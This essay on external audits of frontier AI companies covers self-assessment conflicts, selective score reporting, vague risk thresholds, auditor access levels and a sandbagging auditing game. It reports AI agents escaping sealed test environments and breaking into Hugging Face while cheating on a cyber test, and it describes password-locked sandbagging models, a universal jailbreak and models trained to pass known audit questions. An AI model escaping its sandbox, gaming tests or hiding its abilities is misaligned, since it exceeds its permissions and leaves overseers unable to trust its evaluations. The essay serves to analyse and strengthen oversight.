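# External audits as a remedy for self-assessment conflicts at frontier AI companies

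## How AI companies assess themselves, and what an external audit adds

In an external audit of an AI company, an outside body with access to unpublished company material checks the company's claims about its models, and how it runs its safety work, against evidence and a standard. Accountants have long done something similar for company finances, and testing laboratories for consumer products. The proposal is to extend the practice to the few firms that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI systems at or near the best that exist at the time. These firms include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

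Much of the safety testing still happens inside AI companies, Kumari reported in November 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. In this kind of self-assessment, the company tests its own model and decides what the results mean. Following one model through the process is the easiest way to see what an auditor could add.

### From threshold to system card

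Suppose a company is training a model that its staff expect to be good at breaking into computers. The company has already published a safety framework, a policy that sets capability thresholds. These are levels of ability at which it promises stronger safeguards or some other action. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires additional safeguards as models reach specified levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. For hacking, the threshold might be the point where a model can break into a well-defended network without expert help. The company's leaders set the threshold and may later change it. This is the most open part of the process, because almost no evidence about the model exists yet and anyone can read the policy.

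The company's staff then choose and run the tests. They typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. Some tests measure what the model can do, and others check for bad behaviour. Companies also use red-teaming, in which people try to get round a model's safeguards. The results depend a good deal on choices that look minor from outside, such as which software tools the model gets and how much effort staff put into getting it to show its full ability (known as elicitation). A model that fails a hacking exercise with poor tools may pass it with better ones. The transcripts, scores and any discarded runs stay with the company.

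Test scores have to be interpreted. If the model solves 60% of the exercises but none of the hardest, somebody has to judge whether the exercises resemble real networks, and whether the failures show a limit of the model or a fault in the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure such results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Honest experts could interpret the same score differently. In a self-assessment, the people who hold the evidence also decide how to interpret it, and they work for the company that wants to sell the model.

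Executives then decide whether to release the model, hold it back, or release it with safeguards that make it decline dangerous requests, possibly after several rounds of testing and fixing. They can ask to see any of the evidence, and they can decide without needing agreement from anyone outside the company.

When a company releases a model, after its executives have made their decision, it often publishes a system card, a report that gives test results and safety verdicts. The public first learns some or all of what the staff found from this card, though NPR reports that details of how the company reached its results can be scant. Anthropic's cards run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball,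 2026) singles out that line for comment.

Some models never get a card. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a model can cause harm even if a company uses it internally without releasing it.

### The company knows more, and it gains from one answer

This process has two separate imbalances. The first is information asymmetry: the company knows more than anyone outside because it has the training records, the unreleased versions of the model, the bad test results and the doubts of its own staff. The second is incentive asymmetry: the company benefits if the hacking model falls below the threshold, because it can then launch on schedule. Otherwise it has to pay for safeguards and perhaps delay the launch while competitors carry on. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, since the same firm is pursuing speed and market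 position while judging whether its system is too risky to release.

A company that assesses itself knows more than outsiders do and has a stake in the result. Either problem alone would be fairly manageable. Without a stake, the company could simply report what it knows, apart from details that would help attackers. Outsiders would catch a skewed verdict if the company had no secrets. When both problems are present, outsiders must rely on a company that has a reason to skew its verdict, and they cannot see whether it has done so.

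Neither insiders nor ordinary outside critics can settle the matter, because company staff have the evidence but lack credibility, while critics with no stake usually lack the evidence. An audit is meant to give someone without a stake access to the evidence. Anthropic describes a similar aim in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), where it says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands. It compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because the banks know their own risks best. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. An important difference here is that regulators send bank examiners, whereas AI companies invite their evaluators.

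### What counts as an audit

The fullest definition of frontier AI auditing comes from Brundage and colleagues in January 2026. They describe auditors with "deep, secure access to non-public information" who both verify specific claims, such as how much computing power a company used for training, and evaluate the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They also want audits to cover risks ranging from deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour to model theft and social harms such as addiction.

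For the hacking model, an auditor with this remit could rerun the exercises with better tools and read the transcripts behind the 60%. The auditor could ask the staff who ran the tests whether they agreed with the verdict, then compare the system card with the files.

This definition describes something that barely exists yet. The authors call their vision deliberately ambitious, and they place the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can give. Several of them work at organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so the definition comes partly from people who would do the auditing.

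Other kinds of outside check often go by the same name, and most of what has happened so far belongs among them.

In an outside capability test, an organisation runs its own exercises on a model and reports how the model did. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has done this since 2023. It lists 15 such reports up to September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download and test without permission. A capability test can reveal that a model is better at hacking than its maker believed, but not whether the maker protects the model from theft or keeps its own safety promises.

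A reviewer of a risk report starts from the company's written argument that its risks are acceptable and checks whether the evidence supports it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has been reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A reviewer can find flaws in the argument this way, but dangers that the company left out are much harder to find unless the reviewer can also look beyond the report.

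A compliance review checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* argues that these reviews can make companies follow their frameworks more closely and reassure people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks are the expense and the risk of leaking sensitive information or damaging the company's reputation. The review is also limited because the company writes the framework itself, so a company with a lax framework could pass easily.

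Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Such bodies answer to governments and do not depend on AI companies for income. However, testing a model before release does not show how the company behaves afterwards.

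These categories overlap in practice, because the same team may both test a model and read the risk report. An audit differs in that the auditor can examine more than the document or model the company has offered for inspection, and can judge the findings by a standard the company did not write.

### Checking a verdict and overruling it

People who call for external audits usually want two changes, which they often treat as one. They want the company's own verdict to carry less authority, so that it can no longer release a model just because its own tests put the model below a risk threshold. They also want more outside checking. Either change can happen without the other. A customer can distrust every system card and still have no outside assessment to rely on, and a company can give auditors access, receive a damning report and release the model anyway.

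In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas of risk, and for a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models, The Decoder reported. He based this on the US aviation regulator, whose inspections an aircraft must pass before it ships. The commitment Anthropic made on its own in September covers only third-party checks. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced its first partner for this work, the company wrote that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility".

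That sentence has some merit, since a company that could point to an auditor's signature after a disaster might take less care beforehand. But a company can be responsible for the outcome without having sole power over the decision. Aircraft makers answer for their planes and still need permission to sell them. Anthropic's September commitment makes the company's verdict easier to check but does not change its authority to decide.

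### Five links between a claim and a consequence

An audit checks a company's claim against a standard, but Anthropic and OpenAI both say that no standards yet exist for auditors who work inside AI companies. Even with a claim and a standard, five more conditions must be met before an audit changes anything.

An external audit must meet five conditions, and strength in one does not make up for failure in another. The auditor needs access to the evidence that bears on the company's claim. Without the transcripts from the hacking tests, even an excellent auditor can do little more than repeat the company's figures. The auditor also needs the competence to tell a weak model from a badly built test, or they will approve both. They must be independent enough to reach an unwelcome conclusion, which is harder if they hope the company will renew the arrangement. The findings must be published, or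 at least delivered to someone outside the company, so that its executives are not the only people who learn of them. Finally, someone with the power to delay or change the model has to act on the findings.

Anthropic's own list of requirements, as Clubic sets it out, closely matches the first four: expertise, independence, access and the freedom to publish. It leaves out consequence. A defender could reply that publication brings consequences of its own, and some evidence supports this. In November 2026, an outside report on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its development of new models prompted calls for regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But such public pressure is slow and unreliable, and a company can release a model in the meantime.

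### From outside tests to embedded evaluators

METR, then part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, published its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. For the next two years, outside groups working with the companies mostly ran such tests. The first published reviews of a company's own risk report came in 2025, and Anthropic received several such reviews from METR in the year to October 2026.

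Events in the summer of 2026 made the question urgent. In July, AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed test environments and entered outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack and spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

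On September 12, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic, meaning auditors who work inside the company with ongoing access close to an employee's (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He said they would check whether the company follows its stated practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company would do the same. Later that month, executives of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

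The first programmes followed within weeks. Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner on September 18, and on October 15 it announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Reuters put the team at six people. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Researchers who spoke to NPR thought the terms fell well short of what Altman had promised. Transluce had already said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six weeks at the company, due to start in early December, would not give it access comparable to an employee's.

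## Why a company's own verdict on its model is hard to trust

A company has reasons to both overrate and underrate its new model. Customers and investors pay for ability, so the company gains by overstating what the model can do. But it gains by understating ability where reaching a capability threshold would add costs or delays. These biases affect different tests, so they don't cancel out. For example, a company could claim a record score in mathematics and a reassuringly low one in hacking for the same model.

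A company can lose considerable time and business when its model crosses a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model at the next level, Critical, needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its coming model Astra was Critical at hacking, so it slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Safeguards can also make a model harder to sell if they sometimes stop it partway through long tasks. OpenAI later warned customers that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, and slow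 or stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Companies can also make very different decisions about models with similar abilities. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Anthropic's Mythos on a range of hacking exercises, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic had let only about 40 organisations use Mythos, while OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public with strict guardrails. Either choice may have been reasonable, but neither followed from the scores alone.

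At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who then ran the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves," as Freedom to Tinker reported. A company that does this can skew the verdict without lying by choosing convenient tests, running them at a convenient time, pushing the model more or less hard, wording the threshold loosely, or releasing only some of the results.

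### Publishing the best of many scores

The best-documented case of selective release comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these match-ups, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the site let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks.

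This inflates ratings even if every vote is honest. Each rating is an estimate, with some luck in it. If a company submits N versions and their estimated ratings are β̂₁ to β̂ₙ, the expected value of the highest estimate is greater than the expected value of any single one:

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ]

This holds for any N of two or more, as long as the estimates vary. Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

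The 17-point gap between the identical copies is within the margin of error of about 20 points either way. A company that sees both scores can publish only the higher one. If those margins are 95% intervals, a rough calculation suggests that the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points above its true rating on average. Real versions differ in quality, so part of any gain from choosing the best one would be real.

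The size of Meta's gain is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues showed that Meta had the opportunity to choose among its private versions, but they could not see those versions' scores, so they could not measure how much choosing raised Meta's score. Their simulation doesn't settle the size either, because they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Several of them also work at Cohere, a competitor, and they believed the Arena was showing Cohere's models to voters too rarely. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's view of Meta.

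Selective reporting can also understate danger, as it would if a company ran a hacking test under ten set-ups and reported only the lowest score. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private versions because those versions appeared on a public website, but a hacking test run on a company's own machines leaves no public record.

Companies can also decide which of outside testers' findings to publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it publishes agreed excerpts from evaluators' reports and has "the final say" on what goes into its system cards. As Brundage and colleagues point out, outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company has softened or withheld a bad result.

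### How hard the company pushes

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, as The Decoder reported. The previous best was 2%, according to the economist Paul Romer in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. On April 18, 2025, Epoch AI, the research institute that built the test, published its own result for o3, which was around 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, took Epoch's result as a reason to examine such scores closely.

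OpenAI's score and Epoch's lower one may both be correct. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model could use a lot of computing power on each answer. Dataconomy (2025) also reported that the version on sale may have differed from the one OpenAI tested, and that OpenAI's published results included a lower figure in line with Epoch's. OpenAI had therefore disclosed enough for a careful reader to be cautious, but its headline used the higher score, which came from a set-up that customers could not buy.

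Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions except for a set that Epoch held back. The public learned of OpenAI's funding on the day OpenAI announced o3. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote afterwards that the institute had not yet verified the 25% claim.

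None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, and the difference in computing power could explain much of the gap. But familiarity with a test can raise scores a lot. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Outsiders who saw the o3 score in December could not rule out a smaller effect of that kind.

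A company testing its own model for dangerous abilities gets a more convenient result if it tests less thoroughly. The UK AI Security Institute let GPT-5.5 use up to 50 million tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt on short hacking tasks and 100 million on simulated networks. According to OpenAI, performance was still rising at those limits, so even this result is closer to a minimum than a maximum, and an attacker with more money could get more out of the model. Any tester has to stop somewhere, but a company that stops early spends less and gets a lower score. The model might also underperform deliberately (sandbagging), in which case extra computing power may not help.

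OpenAI made a similar choice about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with extra computing power for each answer. According to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generally treats the ordinary version's safety results as a good guide to Pro, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter. This saves a lot of duplicated work but works less well where the versions diverge. On a test of biochemistry knowledge, the ordinary version scored 32% and Pro 39%, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT 5.5*. OpenAI did run that test on both versions, but readers have to trust that it chose the right tests to run separately on Pro.

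### Thresholds that leave room for argument

A precise score is of limited use if the threshold is vague. OpenAI considers a model Critical at hacking if it can do either of two things. Without human help, it could build zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. These would have to be "of all severity levels" and work against many "hardened" (well-defended) critical systems. Or it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" system must be.

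OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, rated the new models as High at hacking. Within days, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, using a previously unknown flaw to get out of their test environment. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quoted several experts who thought this met the Critical definition. One of them, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, conceded that the words "of all severity levels" gave OpenAI room to argue otherwise, since nobody had established that the exploits were of the most severe kind.

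OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical. In August it still said GPT-5.6 Sol had been assessed at High. That rating could be right, because a break-in at one company is weaker evidence than exploits across "many" critical systems. It is harder to argue that the models don't meet the second part of the definition. That part sets no threshold for severity or number, and the models had devised and carried out an attack over several days. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face wasn't a hardened target or that the strategy wasn't new. But OpenAI decides those points itself, and it would have to halt development if it found the models were Critical.

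An earlier dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which in February 2026 became the first model OpenAI treated as having High hacking ability. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had launched it without the safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour that its framework required at that level. This would have violated SB 53, a California law that obliges large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and keep to them. OpenAI denied the allegation on the basis of one phrase. It said the safeguards applied only when hacking ability came "in conjunction with" the ability to work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

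OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the new model's system card, the same document in which it reported passing. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests. On the evidence Nolan gives, I think the Midas Project's best point was that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before launch, whichever reading was correct.

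OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is even looser. A model becomes Critical if it can do research better than the best human scientists, or if it speeds up progress between model generations fivefold for several months. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI doesn't define "several months" or a generation's worth of progress. The post cites an estimate of how fast training methods are becoming more efficient, one of the field's best-measured trends. The upper end of that estimate is about three times the lower end, so a fivefold speed-up could be hard to tell from measurement error. The post also objects to a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without similar protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change and remain more protective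 than the competitor, but it would judge for itself whether the change added much risk.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

All these factors were present when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and rated its hacking ability High, below Critical. OpenAI had a reasonable amount of evidence for this rating. The model completed 14 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 11 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. When OpenAI set it to work on widely used and well-protected software, it searched for several days and found credible flaws. But it never turned them into a complete working attack, which OpenAI took as evidence against a Critical rating.

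The UK institute's results were broadly compatible with that. In one of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute thought this might mean the model could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once it had access. GPT-5.5 failed a separate test on a simulated industrial control system.

The safeguards were a bigger problem. After six hours of expert work, the institute found a universal jailbreak, a technique that got the model to comply with every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not check the final set-up because the version OpenAI sent back had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model anyway and reported that its own campaigns with outside testers had found no serious jailbreak that still worked.

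In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word on whether GPT-5.5 was safe. He accepted that the model might be entirely safe, but objected that neither OpenAI nor any other developer should be the one to decide. A company that fixes a fault just before launch can truthfully report both the outside test and the fix, even though nobody outside the company has tested the fix.

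OpenAI's choice of tests drew criticism too. Outside groups examined GPT-5.5 for biological, hacking and deception risks, but the LessWrong post points out that none examined self-improvement. OpenAI ruled out a High rating for self-improvement using four tests it chose itself, three of which used its internal code or research problems. In an early copy of the card, this verdict named the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The name was probably left over from an older card, since the text that thezvi quotes has the right one.

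Thezvi found the tests in GPT-5.5's system card thin and doubted that they would reliably catch an unexpected dangerous ability. He called the self-improvement threshold "ludicrously high", but he agreed that the model didn't reach it and thought it was unlikely to pose big new risks. So the dispute is little evidence that OpenAI got its ratings wrong. But even people who agreed with OpenAI had to take important parts of its case on trust.

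### Why silence doesn't give a company away

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that selective reporting should fail. They reasoned that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will end up revealing it, because buyers treat silence as bad news.

Suppose every AI company tests its model for some danger and can prove its score, which runs from 0 (harmless) to 100, with all scores equally common. If outsiders assume that a silent company has the average score of 50, every company below 50 will publish. The companies still silent now average 75, so those between 50 and 75 publish too. This continues, without any regulator requiring it, until only a company with the worst possible score has no reason to publish.

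The argument fails if outsiders don't know whether the evidence exists. Suppose half the companies never ran the test, and their models are no better or worse than the rest. Silence then has an innocent explanation, and the process stops at a score of about 59. The silent group consists of the untested models, which average 50, and the tested models that scored above 59, which average 79. Together they average about 59, so a company with a worse score than that does better by keeping quiet. The companies with the worst scores, about four in ten of those that ran the test, can therefore hide their results.

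A company's verdict on its model is hard to trust if outsiders can't check what the company publishes. A claimed score of 30 might be true, or it might be the lowest of ten attempts. Companies also have legitimate reasons to withhold information, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many details about safety and security should stay confidential. A missing result could mean that the model is dangerous, that nobody ran the test, or that the company is sensibly keeping details from attackers.

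Outsiders can spot missing results more easily when they know which results to expect. Thezvi noticed that OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Pro with ordinary GPT-5.4 in many tests and left out GPT-5.4 Pro, which made it hard to see how much Pro had improved. He wants every company to run all the tests that any of them runs. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions. Either rule would help, though someone would still have to check that the published scores were right.

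### Reasons to believe the company

A company's verdict on its own model deserves some trust. Its staff know the model best and can often tell why it failed a test. If customers caught the company hiding a dangerous model, it could also lose their business. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance with a safety framework, and Nolan reports that penalties could run into millions of dollars. But as with compliance reviews, the company writes the framework it has to follow.

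The best evidence in defence of self-assessment is that companies have reported things that hurt them. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High at hacking without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model it had judged to meet its Critical threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI later cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for stronger safeguards.

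This evidence has limits. The victim of a break-in may disclose it first, so a company gives up less by reporting one than by reporting a bad test score that nobody else has seen. The Critical rating also did not keep Astra off the market for long. OpenAI released the model on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), two days after announcing the rating and less than four weeks after first raising the possibility.

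A frightening verdict can also advertise a model's power. In remarks that Transformer quoted, Sam Altman called Anthropic's warnings about Mythos "incredible marketing". He was talking about a competitor, but the same could apply to Astra. Even so, OpenAI slowed its own development and accepted safeguards that would interrupt paying customers, which a company that always understated its models' risks is unlikely to have done.

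### What an independent check is worth

A verdict can be biased and still carry some information. The following numbers are invented, but they show how much an auditor could add. Suppose that 20% of new models are above some danger threshold. When a model is above it, the company says "below" with probability 0.6, through a mixture of wishful thinking, weak tests and generous interpretation. When the model really is below, the company says so with probability 0.98. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is above the threshold after the company has said "below" is:

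(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.98) = 0.12 / 0.904 ≈ 13%

The company's reassurance reduces the risk only from 20% to 13%. Its admissions are far more informative. If it says "above", the probability rises to 0.08 / 0.096, or about 83%. It is therefore consistent to believe OpenAI about Astra while remaining doubtful when it rates a model below Critical.

The example now adds an independent auditor, who says "below" with probability 0.2 when the model is above the threshold and 0.95 when it isn't. It assumes 1,000 models, of which 200 are above the threshold.

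| Who says "below" | Models really above | Models really below | Chance that a cleared model is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Company alone | 120 | 784 | 13% |
| Company and independent auditor | 24 | about 745 | 3% |
| Company and an auditor who repeats its verdict | 120 | 784 | 13% |

The independent auditor catches 96 of the 120 dangerous models that the company cleared. It also wrongly flags about 39 harmless ones, so roughly three in ten of its flags are wrong, and a company that complains about an audit would sometimes be right.

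The 3% figure holds only if the auditor's mistakes are independent of the company's. If both use the same weak tools, they will tend to miss problems in the same models. If the auditor can check only half the cases and repeats the company's verdict in the rest, and readers don't know which are which, the remaining risk is about 9%.

If an auditor sees only the results the company selected and repeats its verdict, the risk stays at 13%. The auditor would say "below" about every model the company had cleared, dangerous or not, so its opinion adds no information. The audit could still do harm, because a reader who believed it was independent would put the risk at 3%.

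## How much access an auditor needs

An auditor must see more than the results a company selected to add anything to the company's own verdict. How much more access the auditor needs depends on what the company claims. The company with the hacking model, for example, might make four claims: the model can't break into a well-defended network, its safeguards would stop criminals from using it, the model didn't hold back during testing, and staff followed the safety framework and reported everything that mattered. An outsider with an ordinary customer account might disprove the first claim in an afternoon, but checking the last would require access to the company's files.

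Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), more than two years before the first embedded evaluators started work. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading models had worked mainly with this kind of access. White-box access covers everything inside the model, and what the paper calls outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built, tested and used it. Neither of these includes the other, so an auditor with a complete copy of a model can't see what the company trained it on, and an auditor who has only the company's documents can't run experiments on the model.

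### Questioning the finished model

Besides asking a list of test questions, an auditor with black-box access can write prompts by hand to try to get past the model's safeguards, reuse attacks that worked on other models, or run a program that keeps varying a prompt until one version works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much access. The outputs are concrete evidence about the actual system, queries are easy to repeat, and the auditor doesn't need to understand how the model works inside.

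This is often enough to prove a company wrong. If the auditor gets the hacking model into a well-defended network once, the company's first claim is false. It is much harder to prove the company right. Suppose the auditor sends n requests, drawn at random from ordinary use, and none gets a harmful answer. If the model really gives harmful answers at a rate p, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

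If a model answers a fraction p of requests harmfully, the chance that an auditor sees no harmful answers in n random requests falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 10,000 requests with no harmful answers, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 3,300, which is about 300 harmful answers a day for a model that handles a million requests daily. The calculation also assumes that dangerous requests look like ordinary ones, and attackers have every reason to send requests that don't. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box methods are unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on a behaviour), because there are far too many possible inputs to try.

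A developer who knows the auditor's questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor would then report accurate test results that give a misleading picture of the model.

### Removing the safeguards and reading the reasoning

When a model declines to write a cyberattack, an auditor with only black-box access can't tell why. The model may lack the skill, its training may have taught it to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. The reason matters because an attacker can use a jailbreak to get past a refusal or a filter, but not to get a skill the model lacks. An auditor with access to a version without safeguards can measure the skill directly, then test the safeguards separately.

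Access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, helps auditors assess claims about its intentions. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) put four models into simulated scenarios as research assistants inside an AI company, to test whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell a test from real use. The researchers had the full chain of thought for three Claude models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. If a Claude model abandoned a task, they could look for its reasons there. With GPT-5 they had to rely much more on its actions, so finding no sabotage would be weaker evidence about GPT-5's intentions than about Claude's.

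Companies have since shared more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with a wide range of non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

The auditor still has to assume that the chain of thought reflects what drives the model's behaviour. A company could also supply a model slightly different from the one it sells. The UK AI Security Institute ran into a harmless form of this when OpenAI sent back a misconfigured GPT-5.5.

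### Looking inside the model and retraining it

An auditor who can work with a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, has much better tools for finding faults. Someone trying jailbreaks from outside learns only whether each one worked. With access to gradients, which measure how the output would shift after a small change anywhere in the model or its input, the auditor can calculate which change to try next. Safeguards that survive attacks of this kind are stronger evidence for the company's second claim than safeguards that survive black-box attacks.

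The auditor can also examine the model's activations (its internal activity while it works) or fine-tune the model, training it a little further. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that earlier training suppressed but didn't remove, so it is useful for checking the third claim, that the model wasn't holding back.

Checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training, help the auditor find out when a behaviour appeared. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. Access to both matters because an early checkpoint may lack abilities that the model picks up later.

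Companies have a serious objection to sharing a model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box access", which they say would let an auditor run any white-box analysis on the company's machines without being able to copy the model. They also propose secure rooms and legal penalties. Leaks would still be possible, but these safeguards weaken the argument that companies can safely offer only black-box access.

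### The sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether deeper access helps an auditor catch a model that hides its ability. The test was based on an earlier auditing game by Marks and colleagues, but it let one side add decoys meant to cause false alarms.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. To prove that the ability was there, a sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The other three were harmless decoys. They could lose no more than 5 points on any test, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

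A blue team of similar size then had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had trained the models. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but it couldn't retrain them. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and accusing all three decoys. In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 worked examples from a stronger model. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but it still got three of the five models wrong, as many as if it had accused all of them.

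Looking inside the models was of limited help. The blue team used linear probes, which are simple statistical checks for a pattern in a model's activations. The probes correctly signalled deception in one sandbagger across many tests, which no black-box method had done. But they also responded to the decoys' double negatives, and the team found the signals hard to interpret and trust.

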